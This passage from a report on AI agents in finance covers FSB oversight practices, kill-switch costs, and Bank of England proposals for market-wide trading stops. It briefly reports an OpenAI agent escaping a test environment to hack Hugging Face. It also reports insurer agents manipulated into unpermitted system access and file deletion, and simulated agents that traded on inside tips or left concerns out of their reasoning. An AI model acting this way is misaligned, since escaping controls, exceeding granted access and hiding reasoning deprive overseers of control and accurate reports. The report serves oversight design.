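Article 30 requires contracts for such services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves off it. This helps in a commercial dispute or an orderly closure, but it would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving foreign users after the order. The emergency measures would have mattered more. A second American provider might also have been a poor substitute, since the same government could restrict both.

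Contracts offer banks little protection against a sudden shutdown. Research from Queen Mary University of London, cited in the Solicitors Journal, found that AI providers' standard terms often let them suspend a service when the law requires it. Many also excuse the provider from its obligations when a government order prevents it from meeting them, while the customer usually still has to pay. A large bank may be able to negotiate proper notice, a lower fee if it receives a weaker model, or the right to leave without penalty. To keep its risk process running on the evening of a shutdown, though, it would need a tested fallback, which it needs anyway if its supervisor expects it to be able to shut down its own agents.

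### Hosted and open-weight models

A bank can protect itself from a foreign government's order by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can switch it off or change it. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Users can run it without the developer's classifiers, and the developer can't monitor it for misuse. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks.

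The bank would usually have to accept a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. During the shutdown, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported scores on another index of 51 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 60 for Fable 5.

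A model a few months behind the best would be an adequate emergency substitute for much of a bank's work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue. The bank would still need the computers to run an open model and the staff to validate it.

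The same lag roughly limits how long a restriction can keep a new skill scarce. If open models trail by four months, one as capable as Fable 5 would appear around 9 October 2026. The lag is longer for hacking skill, six to seven months, according to an October finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Counting from the release of Mythos 5, an open model with similar hacking skill would arrive around December 2026 or January 2027. But Anthropic had given some partners an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April, and said that Mythos 5 was only comparable or somewhat stronger. Counting from April, the open model would arrive in October or November.

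These dates are extrapolated from averages, so a large jump by one closed model could take longer to match. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, adds that such indexes test models in simple, standardised setups rather than with the coding tools they were trained with. Restrictions may also lengthen the lag, since Fable 5's classifiers are designed to stop rivals from copying its abilities.

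Even a few months can be useful if defenders spend them repairing software. An open model released in December can't exploit a weakness that a bank fixed in July. This is the best argument for restricting Mythos, but also one for letting more banks use it early, because a restriction that keeps out banks as well as attackers wastes much of the time it gains.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

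The United States has tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. In the 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a weapon. Netscape therefore offered its web browser with strong encryption to Americans and with weaker encryption to everyone else. In 1995, a French computer scientist broke a message protected by the weaker encryption in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

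The controls didn't stop strong encryption from spreading. The free program PGP had already reached other countries by 1995, when its author, Phil Zimmermann, published the code as a printed book that people abroad could scan. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. According to the Solicitors Journal, they failed because encryption was available worldwide, so they hurt American companies with no real benefit to security.

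The article points out two differences from encryption that favour controls on AI. Netscape had to give each customer a copy of its program, whereas Anthropic keeps its models on computers it controls and could withdraw them from everyone. A frontier model also usually needs a data centre to run, while encryption worked on an ordinary home computer. But hostile governments have data centres, and open models are catching up with closed ones and often need less hardware. The comparison with encryption therefore fits a hosted model poorly at first, but much better once someone publishes an equally capable model.

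The spread of encryption was also mostly good for banks, because it made online banking safe. A published model with Mythos's skills would help people attack banks as well as defend them, so the failure of these controls could cost banks much more.

In 1997 the US government made an exception for finance in its encryption export rules. It let Netscape and Microsoft supply strong encryption for transactions with banks abroad, almost three years before it relaxed the rules for most other users. A similar exception for Mythos would let European banks use the model to search their own systems for weaknesses, though the government could withdraw the exception at any time.

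## Global guidance on limiting agents inside a firm

The American order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer at once, but everyday limits on a financial agent have to come from the firm that runs it. The main international guidance on setting these limits comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. The FSB published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June and the final text on 15 October. Under the guidance, firms should decide in advance what an agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and how to stop the agent, but they set the numerical limits themselves. Those limits are hard to choose because a person can check only so many actions a day, and a hedge can start losing money if the agent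 is stopped and nobody else adjusts it.

### Twelve voluntary practices

The FSB calls the practices a "menu" and says they are not an international standard, but it strongly encourages boards and senior managers to consult them. Large firms and critical functions may need fuller versions, while a small firm may need only some of the practices. Firms that follow them must still obey local law, so a European firm still needs the kill switch that EU rules require for trading algorithms. The law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, also describes them as practices that firms can consider adopting. However, if a bank ignored them and its agent caused a large loss, a supervisor could ask the bank why it had done so.

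DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices in the final text. The first four cover the whole organisation and the other eight cover individual uses of AI. The examples in the right-hand column are not the FSB's wording.

| Practice | What it could mean for a hedging agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether an agent may trade alone at all |
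| 2. Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for the agent's trades |
| 3. AI risk management | An inventory lists the agent, its tools and its limits |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | The firm revises its controls after a near miss |
| 5. Risk assessment | Staff estimate the largest loss the agent could cause |
| 6. Technology selection | The firm checks whether a fixed formula would do as well |
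| 7. Data governance | Someone checks that prices and positions are complete |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Staff can trace why the agent sold a contract |
| 9. Performance management | Tests cover the agent's steps as well as its final hedge |
| 10. Human oversight | Risky orders wait for a person |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | The firm tests whether outsiders can feed the agent false instructions |
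| 12. Third-party risk management | The firm plans for a change or shutdown at the model's provider |

Sometimes the best control is not to deploy the system. The FSB describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently beat the existing model, which used no AI. Its training data also did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

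### Permissions, records and retirement

In the June draft, the FSB recommends "least privilege", giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. A hedging agent might be allowed to read prices and positions and trade one futures contract, but not to open e-mail or make payments. The FSB also suggests giving each agent its own identifier, so that the firm can trace what it did, and keeping it away from outside systems and other agents until the firm is confident that the agent can deal with them safely. For transactions with customers' money, a firm could require two people to approve large amounts or have a person make the payment.

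DIGIT reports that, in a life insurer's tests, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. If the firm's software denies an agent the right to delete files, the attempt fails whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused it.

Some banks already record which tools each agent can access. Others "certify" an agent for a defined set of uses and then reuse it across the business. This avoids repeated reviews, but a fault in the agent can appear in every process that uses it.

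The FSB accepts that people cannot watch every decision in real time as the number of agents grows, since a single agent may take hundreds of steps towards one goal. It recommends recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. Such logs could show, for example, that a hedging agent has started reading customer records and may be exceeding its task. The log of tool use is better evidence than the written reasoning, because the surrounding software can record every use of a tool, whereas models in the *MemeEconomy* simulation often left their concerns out of what they wrote. Other AI systems may have to do some of the monitoring, but the FSB says the firm and its staff remain accountable.

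The final practices cover an AI system from its first use to its retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). In the draft, the FSB names retirement as one possible response to poor test results. Knight Capital's experience suggests that retiring an agent has to involve more than no longer using it. The firm would need to cancel the agent's passwords and digital keys, disconnect its tools, delete its scheduled tasks, and make sure no other agent could call on it. The underlying model would keep its trading skill even after these steps. An inventory that lists each agent's tools and connections makes the steps much easier to check.

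### What changed between June and October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB cited comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This and other incidents had made policymakers more concerned that AI systems could get around safeguards.

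The final text says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based conditions under which an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the guidance, adds that firms should base these conditions on the risks of the particular use. The June draft had already mentioned approval for high-risk actions, for steps outside an agent's original task and for transactions above a certain value, but it presented these as examples of what firms do. The final text therefore gives the idea more weight.

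For a hedging agent, triggers might include a change of more than $25 million in exposure within an hour, a product the agent has never traded, or a large gap between its calculation and an independent one. Software outside the agent can check all three. The FSB also mentions bringing in a person when a system reports low confidence, but that is a weak trigger for trading agents. In the Alpha Arena contest, the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded.

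The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Its draft had suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to agents as agent use spread. The FSB instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, CNA reports.

The change is sensible because staff controls rely on qualities that agents may lack. A trader told to keep value at risk below $20 million would normally understand that selling insurance against a crash defeats the purpose of the limit, but an agent might not. An agent's commitment to follow the rules is also less reliable. In Onyame and colleagues' simulations, a third of single agents traded on an inside tip even after stating that it would be wrong. A trader who has done a job well for a year will probably do it much the same way next week, but an agent may not. The final text quoted by PYMNTS points out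 that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts.

The comparison with employees was still useful in places. Banks have long given staff individual logins, limited their access and required a second signature on large payments. The FSB's draft listed similar controls for agents separately, so a firm can apply them without treating the agent as an employee.

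### How many actions should a person approve?

The FSB describes several degrees of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision, which suits work such as health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. With a "human in command", people decide how much freedom the agent has and set its limits, but don't approve each step. The FSB considers this suitable for highly autonomous systems. Approval triggers combine the two by letting most actions go ahead and holding a few until a person approves them.

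An invented example shows how the share of actions sent for human review matters. Suppose a hedging agent takes 2,000 actions a day, such as placing or changing an order, and 20 of them are wrong. Software ranks the actions by risk and sends the riskiest 2%, or 40, to one reviewer. The reviewer has 400 minutes a day, or ten minutes per action, which is enough for a proper check that catches 90% of the errors among those actions. Suppose also that with less time per action, the chance of catching an error falls in proportion.

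| Share sent to the reviewer | Reviews a day | Errors among them | Time spent on each | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 10 minutes | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| 2% | 40 | 10 | 10 minutes | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 5% | 100 | 14 | 4 minutes | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 10% | 200 | 16 | 2 minutes | 2.9 | 17.1 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 20 | 12 seconds | 0.4 | 19.6 |

Moving from 2% to 10% puts more errors in front of the reviewer, who catches about two-thirds fewer of them. The firm's oversight would become weaker, but it would look stronger because the firm's records would show five times as many human approvals.

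A second reviewer would help only modestly. Two people could properly check the riskiest 4% of actions. If those 80 actions contained 13 errors, they would catch about 12, compared with nine for one person. Ranking actions by risk more accurately could help more. If the riskiest 40 actions contained 15 errors instead of ten, a single reviewer would catch 13 or 14. Some errors would get through in every case, so the firm would still need hard limits on the loss each could cause.

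The FSB tells firms to look for rubber-stamping, where staff approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. In this example it would be easy to spot, since a careful reviewer would reject about nine actions a day. It would be harder to spot with a better agent, because if only one flagged action in 40 were wrong on average, a careful reviewer would have nothing to reject on about four days in ten. The firm could test reviewers by adding two deliberate errors a day and blocking them from reaching the market. Over 20 working days, a careful reviewer should catch about 36 of these 40 errors.

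Reviews also bunch together on days of violent price swings, when the same triggers might flag 10% of the agent's actions. Checking 200 actions properly would take 33 hours, so hedges would wait in the queue when the firm needed them most. The firm therefore has to decide what happens to unanswered requests. Letting them all through would remove the check on the busiest days, but cancelling them all would leave the firm without its hedges. The firm could instead pass a request to a second person after five minutes, or let the agent make a small part of the trade.

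### What it costs to stop a risk agent

The FSB uses "kill switch" to mean anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the system to people. Either can expose a firm to losses if the agent was managing a hedge that needs regular adjustment.

Suppose a bank has sold put options on $500 million of shares in an index, so it loses money when the index falls. At first, the options cost the bank 50 cents for each dollar the shares lose. Its agent has therefore sold $250 million of index futures, or 1,000 contracts at $250,000 each. Each 1% fall in the index adds 4 cents to the 50 cents, so the agent has to sell another 80 contracts. If the index rises, the agent buys contracts back.

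The bank then stops the agent, and the index falls 3%, which takes $15 million off the value of the shares. The options cost the bank an average of 56 cents per dollar over the fall, or $8.4 million. The futures gain only 50 cents per dollar, or $7.5 million. The bank has lost $0.9 million and is now 240 contracts short of the hedge it needs. The general formula is

loss = ½ × $500 million × 4 × (change in the index)²

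where the 4 comes from the 4-cent rise for each 1% fall, and the change is a fraction, so 3% is 0.03. Because the change is squared, a fall twice as large costs four times as much.

| Fall in the index | Loss if the agent adjusts after each 1% | Loss if nobody adjusts the hedge | Contracts then missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1m | $0.1m | 80 |
| 3% | $0.3m | $0.9m | 240 |
| 6% | $0.6m | $3.6m | 480 |

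A rise in the index would cause the same losses, because the bank would have sold too many futures. But stopping the agent can also save money. If the index fell 3% and then fully recovered, the untouched hedge would lose nothing, while a running agent would lose about $0.6 million by selling low and buying back higher. Stopping mainly makes the result more uncertain, with much larger losses if the market keeps moving one way.

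The bank should still stop an agent that it believes is faulty. If the agent had mistakenly sold 2,000 contracts instead of 1,000, the extra 1,000 would lose $7.5 million if prices rose 3%, more than eight times the cost of leaving the correct hedge untouched.

The bank needs a way to hedge without the agent. Each morning, a separate risk calculator could produce a short table of how many contracts to have sold at each index level: 1,080 after a 1% fall, 1,160 after 2% and 1,240 after 3%. A trader could follow it by hand, though with thousands of positions they would have to hedge the total roughly, using a few heavily traded futures. Traders also need practice, because one who hasn't hedged by hand for two years may be slow during a crisis. DIGIT lists the loss of staff skills among the risks in the FSB's final report.

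The bank also needs a safe state, a position it can leave alone for a while without serious danger. The closest it can come is to cancel the agent's unfilled orders but keep the futures it has already sold. If it closed all 1,000 contracts, a 3% fall would cost it the full $8.4 million. For a longer stoppage, the bank could buy similar options from another dealer so that its own position needed little further adjustment, though they might be expensive in a falling market.

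A gradual handover may avoid some of these costs. The bank could first take away the agent's permission to trade but let it keep proposing orders, which a trader would compare with the table. This works only if the fault leaves the proposals usable. If bad data caused the problem, the independent calculator must not rely on the same data.

Restarting the agent from its old records is risky. If the trader has already sold the missing 240 contracts, the agent will sell 240 more. The agent Lobstar Wilde made a similar mistake when it restarted without a record of the tokens it owned. After a restart, the trading agent should first read its actual position, then propose trades without executing them until its figures match the trader's.

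### The industry's response, and the risk of not using AI

The consultation closed on 22 July. The FSB (2026) lists banking associations, insurance associations and AI standards groups among the respondents. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms, praised the FSB's leadership in a letter of 21 July. JPMorganChase said it was "strongly aligned" with an approach that focuses on outcomes and matches controls to the risk and impact of each system.

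The final guidance lets each firm set its own triggers for review. Banks have an interest in keeping this freedom, but there is also a good reason for it. Requiring every firm to review 2% of an agent's actions would be too much for an agent that sorts invoices and perhaps too little for one that moves customers' money. However, two banks with identical agents could send 0.5% and 10% of actions to a single reviewer each, and both could claim to follow the guidance. A supervisor would need to know how many errors the reviewers catch, as well as how many actions they approve.

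The FSB also tells firms to consider the risk of not adopting AI. In the draft, the FSB gave the example of a firm becoming less able to detect fraud. According to PYMNTS, the final text mentions weaker competitiveness and less capacity to detect and manage cyber threats.

The argument is strongest for cyber defence, because attackers can use AI whether or not a bank does. Competitiveness is a weaker reason to give an agent authority to trade, since fear of falling behind could lead a firm to deploy one before its controls are ready. A firm can also use AI without giving it that authority. In the options example, the agent could calculate each hedge and leave a trader to send the order. This would provide much of the benefit, though it would be slower in a fast market.

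Good controls inside each firm would not address the risk of many firms acting alike. The FSB warns that shared models could cause this and worsen market stress, but it addresses its practices to individual institutions. If 20 banks with the same options position stopped the same faulty agent and the index fell 3%, they would together need to sell 4,800 futures contracts, worth about $1.2 billion, to restore their hedges, possibly within minutes of one another. No bank could see that total from its own records, which is one reason the Bank of England has looked at stops for the whole market.

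## The Bank of England's proposal for market-wide stops

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of stopping trading across a whole market if faulty AI models made it collapse. She presented this as a question for research, and by the end of November the Bank had announced no decision to build such a stop. American exchanges already halt all trading when prices fall far enough, whoever is selling, so these halts should work in a crash caused by AI agents much as they do in any other. A switch that stopped only AI orders would be much harder to build. The flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, suggests that such a switch could also drive away buyers.

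### What Breeden proposed

At the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden warned that agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted. Supervisors therefore need to know whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

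The Bank had already begun experiments with simulated markets to find which features of an agent's design make it herd. Breeden said this work could also explore ways to reduce the danger. Researchers could examine whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which "would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not specify a trigger, design or date for these guardrails.

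A less drastic option than stopping a market might be to change agents' objectives. For example, a regulator could require a fund's agent to penalize selling when prices are falling fast. Few funds would do this voluntarily, because it would leave them with more risk than their rivals in a crash. Agents also don't always follow their instructions.

Her view of human approval seems to have shifted. *New winds blowing*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes an earlier speech in which she said the Bank should think about where it would be content with automated decisions and where there should be a human in the loop. By June 2026 she thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. Controls that act on many trades at once matter more if nobody checks each trade.

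The Bank of England is exploring two kinds of market-wide stop, although the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) mentions only one. A circuit breaker would pause trading for everyone, whereas a market-wide kill switch would stop many firms' AI systems while other traders carried on.

### How existing circuit breakers work

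American exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, with its level at the previous day's close. If it closed at 7,000, these rules would apply the next day:

| Fall from the previous close | Index level | What the exchanges do |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Stop all share trading for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 6,090 | Stop it for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 5,600 | Close for the day |

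The 7% and 13% rules can each apply only once a day, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes of trading. When a rule stops trading, exchanges that trade options and index futures stop at the same time.

A separate system for single shares limits trading to a band around each share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

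The bands catch sudden moves better than steady ones. A share that loses 3% every five minutes may never leave its band, because the band moves down with the average. If a hundred hedging agents sold gradually, the bands might not react, and the market would keep trading until the index had fallen 7%.

British exchanges pause trading in individual shares and have no equivalent of the American index thresholds. A halt to the whole London market would therefore be new for Britain, even under a rule unrelated to AI.

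### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, reported on the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Shares were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned.

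The seller used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts had just changed hands, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next minute. This is sensible when high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of the volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) passing contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

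| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2.41 to 2.45 p.m. | Futures fall more than 5% |
| 2.45 and 28 seconds | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software pauses futures trading for five seconds |
| About 2.51 p.m. | The algorithm finishes its order |
| By 3 p.m. | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The exchange's software paused trading because further automatic sales were about to push the price down too far. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose quickly. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in about six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast. The market recovered despite these sales because buyers had returned.

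The pause therefore seems to have worked without anyone identifying or stopping the seller. This is only one case, and buyers might have returned anyway once futures looked cheap. But the timing is consistent with the pause having helped, and the investigators concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset.

Individual shares recovered later than futures. Many automated trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after unusual price moves. When the systems paused, staff had to decide whether to resume trading, and some firms withdrew completely. With so few real buyers left, some sell orders were filled at placeholder bids as low as one cent, which dealers had never expected anyone to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled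 them.

A switch that turned off AI orders could do the same damage on a larger scale. In 2010 the firms that withdrew included many of the market's usual buyers. If AI agents come to do much of the buying as well as the selling, turning them all off could leave the remaining sellers with no buyers. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole system, has raised the related concern that autonomous trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

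In 2010, the first market-wide threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the market turned upward just before falling that far. Today's 7% rule would probably have closed the market for 15 minutes, at about the time futures began to recover. That would have prevented many of the one-cent trades but also kept out returning buyers.

### What a switch for AI orders would need

An AI switch would first need a way to recognise AI orders, whereas a price-triggered halt needs only a price. British trading venues already record a code for the algorithm responsible for an order, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm uses a language model, or which one. An agent can also pass its order to an ordinary execution algorithm, or recommend a trade that a person then enters.

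Regulators would have to decide how much independence makes an order an AI order. The answer makes a large difference, as a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October shows. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives these figures for the firms that completed the full survey:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
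| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't measure how many agents trade. But a switch limited to broadly autonomous agents would miss almost every firm, while one that applied to every agent involved in a decision would cover most firms. A hedging agent that works within a fixed limit, and could join a wave of selling, would probably belong in the second or third row.

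One way to recognise agents is to register the accounts they use. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests compulsory registration of wallets that agents control, limits on the value or volume of their payments, and powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations. The post calls this "reversible unhobbling", meaning that agents get access to tools that somebody can later withdraw. An exchange could apply the same idea to trading by accepting an agent's orders only through a registered connection. But a firm that didn't want its agent cut off could route the orders through a connection registered to a person, so the exchange would also need inspections and penalties.

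The switch would also need a trigger. Under Breeden's wording, "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", somebody would have to know the cause while prices were still falling. After the flash crash, investigators with full trading records needed almost five months to publish their explanation, and the Chicago exchange disputed how much blame the mutual fund company deserved. American prosecutors took five years to charge Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

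Software could instead detect a pattern, such as many registered agents selling at once, but the event it needs to catch is rare. Suppose faulty models cause a wave of selling on one trading day in 1,000, or about once in four years. Over 1,000 days, a detector that catches 95% of those days and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others would stop AI trading correctly about once and wrongly about ten times. The regulator could avoid nearly all the false alarms by also requiring a 7% fall in the index, but in the United States a fall that large already triggers the ordinary circuit breaker, which stops the market.

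Someone would also need authority to use the switch. Exchanges run price-triggered halts automatically, under rules they publish beforehand, so no official has to decide during a panic. In Britain the FCA can order a venue to suspend trading in a particular share or contract. Bank Underground suggests that the central bank could hold powers for emergencies that threaten financial stability. Those powers would still need a legal basis, and a wrong decision could cost traders billions of pounds.

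Many of the orders would come from outside Britain or go to exchanges abroad. British authorities could stop an agent's orders on British exchanges while the same agent sold similar futures in Chicago. They and their American counterparts would have to agree on what counts as an AI order and act within minutes of each other.

A model's provider could avoid some of these problems by suspending a shared model for customers who use it to trade, without anyone having to label an order. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a provider can do something like this within hours. But a provider can't switch off open-weight copies, and unless it has separated trading from other uses in advance, the suspension would also stop banks from using the model to check for fraud.

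### Three objections to halts

Critics of circuit breakers say traders rush to sell before a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. The evidence is mixed and depends partly on how far apart the thresholds are.

| Episode | First halt | Next threshold | What happened after trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | Dow down 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (7.1%) | Prices reached it in about 25 minutes |
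| China, 7 January 2016 | Index down 5% | 7% | Prices reached it within about two minutes |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | S&P 500 down 7% | 13% | Prices never reached it |

In the first two cases, a trader who hesitated after the first halt risked being unable to sell for the rest of the day. SEC staff who reviewed the 1997 case thought that traders trying to sell before the second halt had probably sped up the fall. China had introduced its system only that week and suspended it the same evening. The American exchanges reviewed their four halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market, with no strong magnet effect. However, the exchanges were judging a system they run, and the emergency support that governments announced that month may also have helped. Even so, the wider gap between thresholds is a plausible reason for the better result.

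AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger. The thresholds are public, and an agent that learns from past trading may discover that selling after a 6% fall works better than waiting for 7%. If many agents discover this, the market in effect has a lower threshold than the one regulators set. An AI-only switch would give agents more reason to sell early than an ordinary halt does, because people could keep selling while the agents were stopped. A regulator could keep the trigger secret, but then firms couldn't plan for it.

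The second objection is that halts shut out people who need to hedge, as Chicago's did in 1987. During a full halt, the exchange price doesn't move, so hedgers lose money if trading resumes at a much lower price. A switch that stops only AI agents is worse for hedgers who rely on them, because prices keep moving while their agents are off. The bank in the earlier options example would lose $0.9 million if a switch froze its agent and the index then fell 3%.

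An exemption for hedging would exempt much of the selling that the switch is meant to stop. If a hundred funds each sell 454 contracts, they are all hedging, but their combined selling is the problem. Slowing trading might work better than halting it. The exchange could let each agent trade a small amount every few minutes, or collect orders from everyone during a pause and match them at a single price. Exchanges already restart trading the second way after many halts, and it gives buyers time to see how much is for sale.

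Finally, traders may move to other markets. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares while other exchanges carried on, and people disagreed afterwards about whether this had made the crash worse. The SEC responded by making pauses in a share apply on every American exchange, but some gaps remained. On the night before 16 March 2020, index futures stopped at their 5% limit, but investors could still sell funds that track the index, and those fell further. The stock market opened the next morning down about 8%, and trading halted almost at once.

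Coordination has therefore reduced this problem within one country. Coordinating across borders is harder, and cryptocurrency markets never close. Firms could also evade a switch that stops only AI agents by having staff enter the trades their agents recommend. This would still partly serve the switch's purpose, because it would slow the selling and put a person back in charge of each order.

None of these objections is a good reason to abandon price-triggered halts, which have worked reasonably well in the United States when the thresholds were far apart. All three are more serious for a switch aimed at AI orders.

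### The British argument over waiting

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, accused the ministry, the Bank and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It said this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, and it asked the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

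The Bank rejected the charge in April. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Breeden said the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse. The committee gave the Bank some credit but criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the "critical third parties" regime before the end of 2026. That regime lets British regulators demand information from important suppliers and give them directions. It could therefore give regulators a legal way to stop a faulty model that many banks share, which a trading halt can't do.

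The committee's criticism was partly fair, because the Bank's simulations may show when agents herd but don't give anyone the power to stop a real market. However, a switch built in January would have had no tested conditions for triggering it.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the FSB. In a letter to the G20 group of large economies at the end of August, he urged financial firms and technology providers to get better at handling software weaknesses and to prepare for more severe scenarios, according to The National (2026). In an article on 30 September, he wrote that authorities should first test models rigorously before and after release, then learn from accidents and near misses, and then establish "credible points of intervention". He accepted that formal rules may follow, but The National quotes him as saying that regulation is not "the right place to start".

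The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, puts this more dramatically. A point of intervention could be a kill switch, a delay to a model's release or a limit on who may use it. Bailey was writing about advanced AI in general, while Breeden's market-wide guardrails were specifically for trading.

Testing first, as Bailey proposes, makes sense for the trigger of an AI switch, since an untested trigger could close markets for no reason. But regulators don't need to finish testing before they require firms to record which agent and model produced each order. Without such records, regulators would struggle to learn much from the accidents and near misses that Bailey wants them to study.

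The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had earlier recommended a more immediate approach. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, from the capital markets department that Tobias Adrian then headed, advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether they needed new or modified controls on sudden price swings in case AI-driven trading set off a flash crash. These included circuit breakers and margin rules, which set how much collateral traders must provide. Such controls apply to everyone, so regulators don't need to identify AI orders, but they also can't use them to stop one faulty model while the rest of the market keeps trading.

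### Where the idea stood in November

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and when they interact. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the system's most important functions limited, and it wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also wanted firms to be able to establish which system had started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. The committee raised this in a discussion of customers' agents and compensation, but firms would need the same information to label orders for an AI switch, so it may be the most practical step towards one.

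The Bank has put more public effort into testing models than into market-wide stops. In November Bailey called for more extensive testing and "better incident reporting, monitoring and follow up", according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey wrote that the Bank wanted stronger international coordination on testing before models reach wider use. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that he wants China to take part.

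Britain was preparing to chair the G20, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to use the role to agree global standards for AI. But President Trump had rejected any global oversight of the big American AI companies, according to Lebanon24's *مثل تربية الأطفال... رئيس بنك إنكلترا يدعو إلى وضع حدود للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account of Bailey's interview with Politico. That makes an international switch for AI orders unlikely soon. Agreements between exchanges on price-triggered halts look more achievable because they require nothing from AI companies.

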